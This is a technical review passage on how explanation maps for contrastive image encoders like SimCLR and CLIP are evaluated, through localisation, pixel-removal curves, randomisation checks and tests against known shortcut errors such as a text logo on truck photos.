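Sammani and colleagues reject localisation as a test of explanations for contrastive encoders. They argue that a classifier has to locate an object to name it, whereas a similarity model only has to find what two images share. They report that explanations of similarity models very rarely cover the whole object in both images, and they expect these explanations to highlight meaningful matching parts instead.

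Their distinction between the two kinds of model is too sharp, because a classifier can also recognise a heron by the reeds around it. But this makes the objection stronger, since it then applies to classifiers as well. Consider an encoder that gets 80% of an image's self-similarity from the reeds and 20% from a heron that covers a quarter of the picture:

| Map | Relevance mass on the heron |
|---|---|
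| Faithful map | 20% |
| Uniform map | 25% |
| Fixed central spot with 60% of its weight on the heron | 60% |

The faithful map gets the lowest localisation score, and the map that ignores the encoder gets the highest. A researcher who chose a method by this score would therefore miss that the encoder relies on the background.

SimCLR may rely partly on the background. In an example from Møller and colleagues, NEM-U's map for SimCLR covered the background as well as the animal in focus, while its map for an encoder trained with labels concentrated on the animal's ears and face. If both maps are faithful, SimCLR's map should have the lower relevance mass.

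This also complicates comparisons between encoders. RELAX's localisation scores were highest for the encoder trained with labels, and Wickstrøm and colleagues infer that labels provide useful additional information. That encoder may rely more on objects, or RELAX may explain it more accurately. The scores cannot distinguish these possibilities without independent evidence of what each encoder uses. Similarly, *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains classifiers to attend to regions that people have marked, treats the pointing game as a measure of agreement with the marked region and says that this does not establish causal reliance.

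*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a version of the pointing game that avoids part of the problem. Like the grid test for linear probes, it combines several photographs into one image, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, but it explains the image's similarity to a text label. The evidence for "koala" should come from the koala photograph, whether from the animal or the branches around it, so the test does not penalise an encoder for using the background.

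The paper applies this test to CLIP and similar models. The test could be extended to SimCLR by using COCOA with other koala photographs as the corpus. Self-similarity would not work, because all four photographs contribute to the embedding of the combined image, so no single one is the correct answer.

### What people preferred

Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to judge maps for ten VOC images. For each image, the participants saw six maps in random order and chose the one that agreed most with how they would explain the image's important content. One of the six was random noise. The 130 votes were:

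| RELAX | U-RELAX | Averaged gradients | Guided gradients | Smoothed gradients | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 29 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

RELAX and U-RELAX together received 83% of the votes. Some participants said that when several maps marked the same object, they preferred RELAX because it highlighted the whole object, while the gradient maps highlighted its edges. RELAX received 79 votes and U-RELAX, which filters out uncertain pixels, received 29, so the filtering did not seem to make the maps more appealing.

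Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, that most participants came from one country, and that people had to choose one map even when they might have preferred none or several. Each person also cast ten votes, so the 130 votes are not independent. Even so, the gap between RELAX and the gradient maps is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

The preference is therefore good evidence that people find RELAX's maps easier to relate to what they see in a photograph, but not that the maps are faithful to the encoder. The question was about the image, so participants could answer it without knowing that an encoder existed. If an encoder had relied on the reeds, a participant following the instructions would still have chosen the map that highlighted the heron.

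## Removing pixels to test an explanation

A map may highlight a heron because the encoder uses the heron, or only because the heron is in the middle of the photograph. One way to check is to hide the highlighted pixels and run the encoder again. If the map is right, the output should change more than when other pixels are hidden. Such tests aim to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the network uses.

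Pixel-removal tests on a classifier track the probability of the predicted class. SimCLR and SimSiam don't output class probabilities, so researchers have had to choose something else to measure, and the choice affects which explanation method scores best.

### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The area under each curve summarises the result. A good map should have a small deletion area, because the score falls early, and a large insertion area, because the score rises early.

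Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a heron. A map divides the photograph into four equal parts and ranks them neck, body, reeds, sky:

| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.325 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion. Ranking the parts from sky to neck instead would swap the two areas, because deleting parts in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order. Since a random ranking is as likely as its reverse, random maps should have the same average area on both tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on SimCLR, random maps scored 0.269 for insertion and 0.268 for deletion.

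The two tests can disagree about which of two maps is better. Suppose a photograph shows two similar herons among reeds and has a score of 0.90. One map marks both herons, and another marks one heron and the reeds. Keeping only the marked parts gives 0.80 for the first map and 0.88 for the second, so the second seems better. Removing the marked parts lowers the score to 0.30 for the first map but only to 0.75 for the second, which leaves one heron visible, so the first seems better on this test.

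Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between three common criteria: whether the marked features are sufficient for the output, whether the output depends on them, and whether the map's values predict how much the output changes. They argue that the choice of criterion should be justified by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. For example, a user who wants a crop that reproduces the embedding needs sufficient pixels, while a user who worries that the encoder relies on reeds needs to know how the embedding changes when the reeds are removed.

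### Measuring the shift of the embedding

The most direct substitute for a class probability is the distance the embedding moves. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the M most important pixels with a baseline and measured

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

where x′ is the altered image. In 2022, they ran this test on two autoencoders and on a ResNet-18 that they had trained with SimCLR on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. For every method, hiding the first few pixels moved the embedding sharply, and hiding more added less and less. All the methods beat random removal, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders.

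This measure needs no labels and covers the whole embedding, but like the inner product, it also counts changes in length that don't affect a cosine search.

The measure is also closely related to the inner product g that these methods explain:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+\lVert f(x')\rVert^2-2\,g_x(x')$$

For altered images whose embeddings have the same length, a lower inner product always means a larger shift in the embedding. The test therefore shows that the methods divide the inner product sensibly among the pixels, but it can't show that the inner product was the right quantity to explain.

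### Using a different network as the judge

Wickstrøm and colleagues used the classifier AlexNet to provide the class probability. Their monotonicity score measures the correlation between the size of a pixel's attribution and the uncertainty that the pixel causes in AlexNet's probability estimate. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and repeated the test three times. For SimCLR, RELAX scored 20.2, U-RELAX 22.9 and averaged gradients 14.8, where 100 would apparently be a perfect correlation.

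The maps explained SimCLR, but the scores came from AlexNet, so the test shows whether the pixels that matter to SimCLR's embedding also matter to AlexNet's classification. If SimCLR relied on reeds and AlexNet on the bird, a faithful map of SimCLR would score badly. Agreement with AlexNet, like overlap with human outlines, is some evidence that a map isn't noise, but it doesn't measure how faithful the map is to SimCLR.

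Møller and colleagues ran a better-matched version in the appendix of the NEM-U paper, explaining the embedding of a ResNet-50 classifier and scoring the maps with the same network's class output. NEM-U had the highest monotonicity, 0.568, followed by label-free Integrated Gradients at 0.512, RELAX at 0.463 and U-RELAX at 0.441. U-RELAX had beaten RELAX by 23.6 to 18.3 when Wickstrøm and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with labels and used AlexNet to score the maps. The advantage of filtering out uncertain pixels may have depended on that use of AlexNet. But the matched version was possible only because this network had a classifier, so it does not test SimCLR.

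### Dividing similarity by the size of the mask

For encoders without labels, Møller and colleagues avoided curves altogether. They argue that distances in a high-dimensional embedding space are hard to interpret, so deletion and insertion curves may mislead. They also consider it unfair to compare NEM-U, which selects a set of pixels, with methods that rank every pixel. Their score is the cosine similarity between the masked and original images, divided by the average mask value. For SimCLR, it gave these results:

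| Mask | VOC similarity | VOC mask size | VOC score | COCO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEM-U | 0.90 | 0.21 | 4.33 | 14.09 |
| U-RELAX | 0.84 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 4.06 |
| Random half of the pixels | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.38 |

NEM-U's large lead on COCO comes from its tiny masks, which had an average value of only 0.06. The similarity fell to 0.82. Dividing by mask size can raise the score even when a mask discards information, as long as the mask's size falls proportionally more than the similarity.

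Dimming pixels, which NEM-U's training loss penalises, can also raise the score. If the encoder ignored brightness, a uniform mask of 0.05 would score 20. U-RELAX's masks probably benefit from some dimming, since they keep about half of the pixels but have an average value of 0.20. Plotting similarity against the share of pixels left at full brightness would avoid this problem.

### Testing COCOA with a linear probe

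Lin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the encoder's embeddings and tracked the probability it gave to the corpus's class. For each of 250 images, they replaced pixels with those of a blurred copy, and they ran the whole experiment five times. SimCLR was trained on ImageNet and SimSiam on CIFAR-10. In the results below, each image belongs to the same class as its corpus:

| Method and target | SimCLR insertion | SimCLR deletion | SimSiam insertion | SimSiam deletion |
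|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, self-similarity | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 |
| Integrated Gradients, COCOA | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.386 | 0.230 |
| Gradient SHAP, self-similarity | 0.409 | 0.131 | 0.500 | 0.244 |
| Gradient SHAP, COCOA | 0.445 | 0.123 | 0.508 | 0.211 |
| Random masking, self-similarity | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.630 | 0.283 |
| Random masking, COCOA | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.663 | 0.256 |
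| Random maps | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

Every method did much better than random maps, which is good evidence that even self-similarity maps highlight pixels that matter for a later classification. COCOA did better than self-similarity in eleven of their twelve comparisons. The exception was insertion on SimSiam with Integrated Gradients, where self-similarity scored 0.403 and COCOA scored 0.386, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

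For SimSiam, the attribution method mattered much more than the target. Switching from Integrated Gradients to random masking raised the insertion score for self-similarity by 0.227 but made the deletion score worse. Switching from self-similarity to COCOA never raised the insertion score by more than 0.033. Random masking may help insertion but hurt deletion because it produces smooth maps, so the insertion test restores whole patches that look like parts of a photograph. Integrated Gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels, and removing these disrupts texture across the image.

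Lin and colleagues also tested the two parts of COCOA, the corpus and the foil, separately. With random masking on SimCLR, adding a foil to self-similarity raised the insertion score from 0.396 to 0.424. Using a corpus of example images from the class without a foil gave 0.394, and using both gave 0.456. The corpus therefore helped only when combined with a foil.

Those examples also give COCOA an advantage. Lin and colleagues gave it 100 training images for each class, chosen by label, then scored the maps with a probe trained on the same labels. A self-similarity map uses no class information. If the embedding records both the heron and the reeds, a faithful self-similarity map should show both, but the score from a "heron" probe may depend only on the pixels on the bird. COCOA's lead shows that it better explains resemblance to a class, but not that it better explains the whole embedding.

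### When the corpus is another class

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with a corpus from a different class than the image. With random masking on SimSiam, insertion scores were 0.107 for COCOA, 0.070 for random maps and 0.039 for self-similarity, which put self-similarity below the random maps.

But this test does not measure what self-similarity maps are meant to show. Suppose the image shows a dog and the corpus consists of cats, so the score is the probability of "cat". COCOA highlights the pixels that make the dog resemble a cat, so restoring them first should raise that probability. A self-similarity map instead highlights the pixels that make the image resemble itself. Restoring those first makes the dog recognisable early, which lowers the probability of "cat", so a good self-similarity map should score below chance.

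The deletion scores were 0.031 for COCOA, 0.080 for self-similarity and 0.070 for random maps, which fits this account. SimCLR was tested on ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and every average probability was below 0.2%, so the differences have little practical meaning.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that the standard insertion and deletion tests measure the influence of pixels but not whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. A map that highlights a dog's fur could do well on a deletion test for "dog" even if the same fur would suit a cat. Asking which pixels favour "cat" in a picture of a dog tests this distinction directly.

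### Scoring a method on its own target

Lin and colleagues also ran the insertion and deletion tests with COCOA's own score, using the same corpus and foil as for the maps. COCOA did best with every attribution method, encoder and dataset, which they call "perhaps unsurprising". Self-similarity would have a similar advantage in a test that measured self-similarity.

Such a test is still useful for comparing attribution methods that explain the same target. If Integrated Gradients and random masking both explain COCOA's score, the test can show which better identifies the pixels that change it. Using that score to choose between COCOA and self-similarity would unfairly favour COCOA. Measuring similarity to new images from the same class would remove some of this advantage, because a map could no longer benefit from peculiarities of the original corpus, but it would still favour a method that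 used images of that class.

Learned masks carry a related risk, because training can optimise almost the same quantity that the test measures. NEM-U is trained to keep cosine similarity high with a small mask, and its appendix reports cosine similarity and mask size as the evaluation scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines this risk in classifiers by optimising maps directly for the insertion curve and then inspecting the internal computation that produces the score. The concern is "pathway rerouting", in which the masked image gets the expected output through different internal features. A comparable check for SimCLR would compare the masked and original images at earlier layers as well as at the embedding.

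*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately incorrect map called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing measures. The survey also finds that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests usually rank methods differently.

### Removing pixels from one image or both

For methods that explain a pair of images, the natural output to track is the similarity between them. Sammani and colleagues measured it in two ways on 2,000 ImageNet images, removing or restoring 224 pixels at a time. In the simultaneous test, both images lose pixels at each step. In the conditional test, only one image loses pixels, and the researchers then swap the images' roles and repeat the test.

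The SimSiam results for three of their methods were as follows. "Guided" means that the gradient calculation discards negative values at each ReLU.

| Method | Deletion, both images | Deletion, one image | Insertion, both images | Insertion, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.830 | 0.126 | 0.926 | 0.810 |
| Conditional Occlusion | 0.549 | 0.279 | 0.809 | 0.640 |
| Pairwise Occlusion | 0.459 | 0.357 | 0.723 | 0.600 |

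Lower deletion scores are better. Pairwise Occlusion had the best score of all 17 variants when both images lost pixels and the worst when only one did. Guided Averaged Transforms had the worst score when both lost pixels and almost the best when only one did. The smaller of two SimCLRv2 encoders showed the same reversal. Guided Averaged Transforms scored 0.915 when both images lost pixels and 0.075 when only one did, while Pairwise Occlusion scored 0.632 and 0.278.

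Sammani and colleagues attribute the high scores in the simultaneous test to the context left in both images, which can keep the similarity high. A more basic problem is probably that removing pixels can itself make the images more alike. If the program replaces removed pixels with the same colour in both images, the images become identical once all the pixels are gone, and their cosine is 1. The curve therefore has to rise again at the end, even for a perfect map. Scattered removal can also make two photographs look alike long before that, because both contain the same kind of damage.

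Another of their measures supports this explanation. It records how far the similarity drops when the encoder receives only the regions that the map highlights. For guided Averaged Transforms on SimSiam, the drop was 0.227 when both images were masked and 0.874 when only one was, so the masked images resembled each other much more than they resembled the originals.

The simultaneous test may also give good scores to maps that don't correspond to each other. If one map removes the left half of a photograph and the other removes the right half, the remaining parts have little in common and the similarity falls quickly. Pairwise Occlusion places its rectangles at random in each image, so its scores could benefit from such mismatches. The conditional test is a better guide to which pixels matter, although it treats each map separately and doesn't check which regions match.

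The pixel-removal test is biased against Pairwise Occlusion. The method gives every pixel in a rectangle the same value, and Sammani and colleagues point out that this produces flat stretches in the curve when the test removes pixels individually. Removing whole rectangles would be fairer.

*Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) applies the conditional design to handwriting. It leaves the query intact and removes only black pixels from the retrieved page, since deleting blank paper would change nothing. It then compares the resulting curve with one from random removal. Sammani and colleagues' comparison includes no random maps, so it shows which methods perform better than others but not how much better than chance any of them performs.

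### Do better explanation scores mean a better encoder?

Sammani and colleagues also compared the explanation scores of their five encoders with the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. For the occlusion methods, probe accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the insertion scores and at 0.65 with the scores for showing only the highlighted regions. With five encoders, a correlation of at least 0.75 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven. For the other methods, Sammani and colleagues excluded SimSiam as an outlier, which left four encoders.

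They acknowledge that five encoders may be too few for an accurate result. Even a reliable correlation would not show that the maps were more faithful for the better encoders, because those encoders could lose or regain similarity faster no matter which pixels were chosen.

### Images unlike any in the training data

A removal test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and as with RELAX's masks, the replacement itself can change the embedding. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier with over 2,000 ImageNet images, using fills such as black, noise, blur and shuffled pixels. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the fill.

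The best ranking of pixels depends on how they are removed, even for a linear model, whose score is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ. Replacing a pixel with black removes wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by wᵢ times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. Integrated Gradients may therefore have had an advantage in Crabbé and van der Schaar's test if the replacement pixels came from the same baseline as the attributions.

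In Picard and colleagues' experiments, the insertion test gave more stable rankings than the deletion test, but worryingly, this was because 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The deletion test's score came mostly from familiar images. They suggest that insertion favours whichever map restores the image to something familiar in the fewest steps. COCOA's insertion and deletion scores are therefore worth reading together, and they mostly agree, which is reassuring.

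None of the tested fills both removed information and kept the images similar to the training data. SimCLR's encoder is trained on blurred images, so a blurred patch is less unusual for it than for many classifiers. But training also makes its outputs similar for blurred and sharp views of the same image, so mild blur may remove little of the information it uses.

Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill image that produces zeros in the network's penultimate layer. In a SimCLR encoder with its projection head removed, the corresponding layer is the embedding. An image made only of this fill would have an embedding of length zero, for which cosine similarity is undefined. Their fill could work in a test that uses inner products, but a test that uses cosine similarity would need a different solution.

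One can also test an explanation without altering the image. *From What to How* (2025) ranks learned components inside CLIP by their relevance to the similarity between an image and a label, then switches them off or on in that order. Random orders consistently did worst. This method avoids black patches, but it tests explanations made of components, so it can't show whether a pixel map is right.

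A simpler improvement is to add a control to the ordinary pixel test. A random ranking removes scattered pixels, whereas a RELAX map removes smooth patches, so the two produce different kinds of unnatural image. The control would use the RELAX map of another photograph, which also removes smooth patches but in the wrong places. If the correct map still changes the embedding more, the shape of the patches can't explain the difference.

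### Encoders that tolerate missing regions

Because SimCLR and SimSiam train on crops, their embeddings may hardly change when part of an image is removed. Deletion curves would then be flat and differ little between maps.

In Møller and colleagues' COCO results for SimCLR, the similarity was still 0.96 with the small region that NEM-U highlighted hidden, but removing half of the individual pixels at random lowered it to 0.69. SimCLR may be less affected by a missing region than by damage spread over the whole image, although the random test also removed far more pixels.

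Training on crops can't be the full explanation. DINO also trains on crops, but in the same study, removing the highlighted region lowered its similarity to 0.67 on COCO. That region was larger, though, at about a third of the image.

One reply is that a faithful explanation should reflect the encoder's tolerance. If the embedding stays the same without the heron, it would be wrong to say the encoder needs the heron. This is a good answer for a user who wants to know what the embedding depends on, but it doesn't help much in choosing between maps, because good and bad maps get similar scores when the curve is flat.

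Deletion scores are hard to compare between encoders because a lower area under the deletion curve may mean that the map is better or that the encoder is more sensitive to missing pixels. Comparing methods on the same encoder avoids this problem, and so does reporting each result relative to random removal.

A method's success on classifiers is also weak evidence of how it will perform on SimCLR, because rankings of methods can vary widely even among classifiers. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight classifiers in 2026, and the rankings on the pointing game had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks. Their removal test, faithfulness correlation, barely separated the methods, perhaps partly because the output changed so little. They altered only 224 pixels at a time, less than 0.5% of the image, and caution that the result applies to that configuration.

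### Randomising the encoder's weights

A different kind of check leaves the image unchanged and replaces the encoder's weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining the trained encoder. A map that always highlights the centre of the image would fail this check, even though it can score very well on localisation.

Sammani and colleagues applied this check to seven versions of their methods, randomising the layers one after another from last to first. They concluded that all seven passed, because the maps lost their structure and eventually went to zero.

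They judged the maps by eye, however, and the test is easy to pass. If a random encoder gives almost every image the same embedding, the similarity stays near 1 whichever pixels the program hides, so any occlusion map will be close to zero. Even a method that assigned importance to the wrong pixels in the trained encoder would therefore pass.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures how much an explanation map depends on the model's weights, instead of judging this by eye. It reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers and computes one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. A result near zero means the map hardly depends on those layers' weights. The calculation needs no labels, so it would work for SimCLR and SimSiam without changes.

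Another common check, described in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), requires labels. Researchers train a second network on shuffled labels and test whether its maps differ from the original network's. The closest equivalent for SimCLR would be to train a second encoder on positive pairs taken from different photographs, so that the two views have nothing systematic in common. This would be a stricter test than a comparison with a randomly weighted encoder, because the second encoder would also be trained, but it would require a full training run.

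*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness measure and one stability measure. Sammani and colleagues measured stability by adding slight noise to the images and recording how much the maps changed, so lower scores mean more stable maps. On SimSiam, guided Averaged Transforms scored 1.711, compared with 3.168 for guided gradients multiplied by the pixel values. A map that always shows the same central spot would score zero, so stability counts in a map's favour only if the map also changes when the encoder's weights change.

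## Testing explanations against known errors of the encoder

Suppose an attribution map indicates that an encoder relies on the reeds in photographs of herons. If the map is right, a classifier built on that encoder should do badly on herons on a lawn and mistake other birds for herons when they stand among reeds. Collecting such photographs would test both predictions. This is a harder test than measuring the map's overlap with an outline of the heron, because the predictions could turn out wrong. It also uses ordinary photographs, so it doesn't require covering parts of an image with black patches.

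A correct answer that depends on an irrelevant feature is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Kauffmann and colleagues searched for such effects in encoders trained without labels, including SimCLR, and then tested whether the effects led to errors. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

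### People in photographs of fish

Kauffmann and colleagues downloaded SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, along with an encoder trained with labels for comparison. They trained a linear classifier on each one to distinguish the 16 fish classes in ImageNet. They then applied BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, to photographs of people holding fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the people's bodies, and CLIP matched their faces. The fish contributed little to the similarity in all three, whereas the encoder trained with labels matched the fish.

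In ImageNet, people appear with some kinds of fish much more often than with others, so a classifier can use them as a clue to the species. To remove this clue, the researchers used an object detector to select the test photographs that contained people. They then reweighted the classes so that none counted as more than ten photographs. The preprint's supplement also gives results for photographs without people:

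| Encoder | All fish photographs | With people, reweighted | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

With people in every photograph, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins, compared with 2.0 for the encoder trained with labels. This fits the BiLRP result. However, all four encoders scored below their full-set accuracy both on photographs with people and on photographs without them. Since every photograph belongs to one of these two groups, this could not happen unless the reweighting had lowered at least one of the figures. Part of the fall may therefore come from giving more weight to difficult classes.

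The lower accuracy without people is consistent with the explanation, because a classifier that uses people as a clue to "coho", a kind of salmon, should also do worse on a coho that nobody is holding. But SimCLR lost 3.8 points on these photographs and the encoder trained with labels lost 4.3, so this column gives no evidence of a weakness specific to SimCLR.

The sample is also small. If six classes had 35 photographs with people and the other ten had five each, the sampling error for an accuracy near 80% would be about 3 points. SimCLR's accuracy fell by little more than that, but the fall for Barlow Twins is harder to attribute to sampling error.

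The kinds of errors are better evidence. People appear most often in six of the classes, including coho, tench and sturgeon. In the photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors for SimCLR and Barlow Twins were incorrect predictions of one of these six classes, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained with labels. Some of these fish look alike, which may be why the share was above half even for that encoder. The higher share for SimCLR and Barlow Twins is still what we would expect if they relied more on people. Editing the person out of each photograph and leaving the fish would test this more directly.

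### A logo on every truck

The same study includes a better-controlled test, in which only one thing changed in each photograph. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs of eight kinds of truck. If BiLRP was right, the logo should make the classifier built on CLIP make more errors, but not the one built on SimCLR.

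CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a net loss of 18 photographs. SimCLR's fell from 74.8% to 74.5%, a net loss of one, and Barlow Twins' did not change. Of CLIP's errors on the altered photographs, 55.1% were wrong guesses of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. The explanation therefore correctly predicted both which encoder would fail and which wrong answer it would give. A plain patch of the same size in the same corner would have been a useful control, but a general disturbance seems unlikely to cause so many wrong guesses of "garbage truck".

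(The supplement's text gives 77.7% for SimCLR on the original photographs, where its table and the main paper give 74.8%. The higher figure would mean a fall of about 3 points, but the text also puts the largest fall among the encoders other than CLIP at under 1%, so the table is probably right.)

The researchers had help finding this logo. They note that earlier work had already found that classifiers trained with labels relied on logos to recognize garbage trucks. The test therefore shows that BiLRP can identify which encoders use a suspected feature, but it is weaker evidence that BiLRP would reveal a feature nobody suspected.

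They also tried to repair CLIP by removing the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text:

| Channels removed | Original photographs | With the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten channels eliminated almost all the damage without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. This further supports the explanation, because the repair directly changes the suspected cause inside the encoder. The repair might harm other uses of CLIP, such as recognising shop signs, and the truck test does not measure that. The study does not include a similar repair of SimCLR's reliance on people.

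### Is cropping the cause?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between SimCLR and CLIP to their training. SimCLR learns to match two random crops of the same photograph, and a person who fills much of the center is likely to appear in both. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and text or a face in the photograph often helps to identify the right caption.

Cropping strongly favours the centre of a photograph. If each crop is a square that covers half the area of a square photograph, it always contains the centre, but it contains a point one tenth of the way in from the left and bottom edges only about 12% of the time. Both crops contain that point only 1.4% of the time, so a small logo in the corner is of little use for matching the crops.

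This explains why SimCLR ignores the logo, but not fully why it gives more weight to the person than to the fish. Someone posing with a catch usually holds it in front of the body, so the fish is near the centre too. The person's larger size may matter, since even a small crop is likely to include some clothing. Retraining SimCLR with larger crops, or with crops that always include the fish, would test this, but the study used only published encoders.

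Results for DINO, which also trains on crops, suggest that cropping is not enough by itself to make an encoder rely heavily on an object's surroundings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removed one image patch at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. It then divided the largest effect outside the object's bounding box by the largest effect inside it. On photographs that all three of the tested models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for a transformer trained with labels and 0.68 for one trained to fill in missing patches. DINO relied least on the surroundings, although its training and architecture differ from SimCLR's in many ways.

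Kang and colleagues also checked whether a high ratio is associated with errors. For the transformer trained with labels, the average ratio rose to 0.94 on photographs that at least one model misclassified. But when the object's box covered more than 80 of the 196 patches, the ratio was lower on the misclassified photographs, both for this model and for the one that fills in patches. Relying on the surroundings is therefore not always associated with errors, and in ordinary photographs the surroundings are often a useful clue.

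### Text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a medical error with more serious consequences, though its cause is less certain. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. BiLRP showed that the model matched pairs of positive scans by the text annotations printed on them instead of by signs of disease.

The scans came from two collections. One held 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health, all made before the pandemic and therefore negative. The other, from GitHub, held 342 positive and 193 negative scans from many sources. A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified none of the National Institutes of Health scans as positive, but misclassified 40% of the negative scans from GitHub.

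That 40% is only 10 of 25 test scans, although the contrast with none out of 45 is still striking. A bigger problem is that every positive scan came from GitHub, so anything that distinguishes the two collections would produce the same errors. The classifier could have used the text, but it could also have used differences between X-ray machines or in how the hospitals processed the images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites studies of a similar problem, in which encoders for tissue images recorded differences between scanners and laboratories, which lowered diagnostic accuracy.

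Attribution maps for the linear classifier highlighted the text annotations, including when averaged over groups of scans. Erasing the annotations, or copying them from one collection's scans to the other's, would show how many of the false alarms they caused.

Another of their experiments, on detecting manufacturing defects, avoids this problem. The detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones, pixel by pixel. Its explanation showed that it responded partly to fine, noise-like detail. When the researchers resized the images with a method that smooths away such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Training it on blurred images restored most of the lost performance. The experiment did not involve a contrastive encoder, but the same approach would suit SimCLR because it changes only the feature that the explanation identifies.

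### Other explanation methods on the same photographs

These results support BiLRP and, to a lesser extent, layer-wise relevance propagation, which the researchers used on the linear classifiers. They did not try self-similarity or COCOA, so the study can't show whether those methods would have found the same problems. They illustrate BiLRP with a few pairs, but give no rule for choosing them and don't report how often SimCLR matched people across the fish photographs. A count would make the prediction more precise, since the classes with the most matches between people should lose the most accuracy.

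Self-similarity would probably have highlighted the people too, but this would be hard to interpret, because an encoder can encode a person in detail and still encode the fish well enough for a classifier to ignore the person. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes this pattern in clinical studies, where models encoded age or sex but did not always use it in ways that made their predictions unfair.

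In the fish experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues plotted the embeddings so that similar ones lay close together. Photographs with people formed groups for every encoder, even the one trained with labels, whose classifier relied mainly on the fish. Representing people in the embeddings is therefore not enough to cause the error.

COCOA might come closer to answering the right question. With photographs of coho as the corpus and other fish as the foil, its map would show what makes a photograph more similar to the coho pictures than to the others. If the map highlighted the angler, researchers could predict that the classifier would label other fish "coho" when someone was holding them. To compare the methods fairly, they could measure the share of importance each map places on the person, then edit the person out and see which method's shares best predict when the classifier's label changes.

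### Planting a feature during training

With natural photographs, researchers cannot be fully sure which features an encoder uses. They can reduce this doubt by adding a feature to the training images that makes the encoder's task easy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with SimCLR in *Zero-Flow Encoders*. They gave each image its own patch of random colours in the top left corner, covering about a ninth of the picture. Two views of one image then shared a patch that no other image had, so the encoder could match them using the patch alone.

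With the patches, SimCLR's loss fell almost to zero. A linear probe scored 10.00% on STL-10, which is chance for its ten classes and 60 points lower than without the patches. On ImageNet, the probe also fell to chance, from about 15% to 0.10%. When Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from SimCLR's embeddings, it reproduced the patch but no recognisable part of the photograph.

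Different crops may explain why this result differs from the truck experiment, in which SimCLR ignored a logo in the corner. Wang and colleagues used crops that covered at least 80% of the image, so most of the patch usually remained in both views. SimCLR's standard crops can cover as little as 8%. Together, the results support the idea that cropping determines which features SimCLR can use, although the patch was also larger than the logo and unique to each image.

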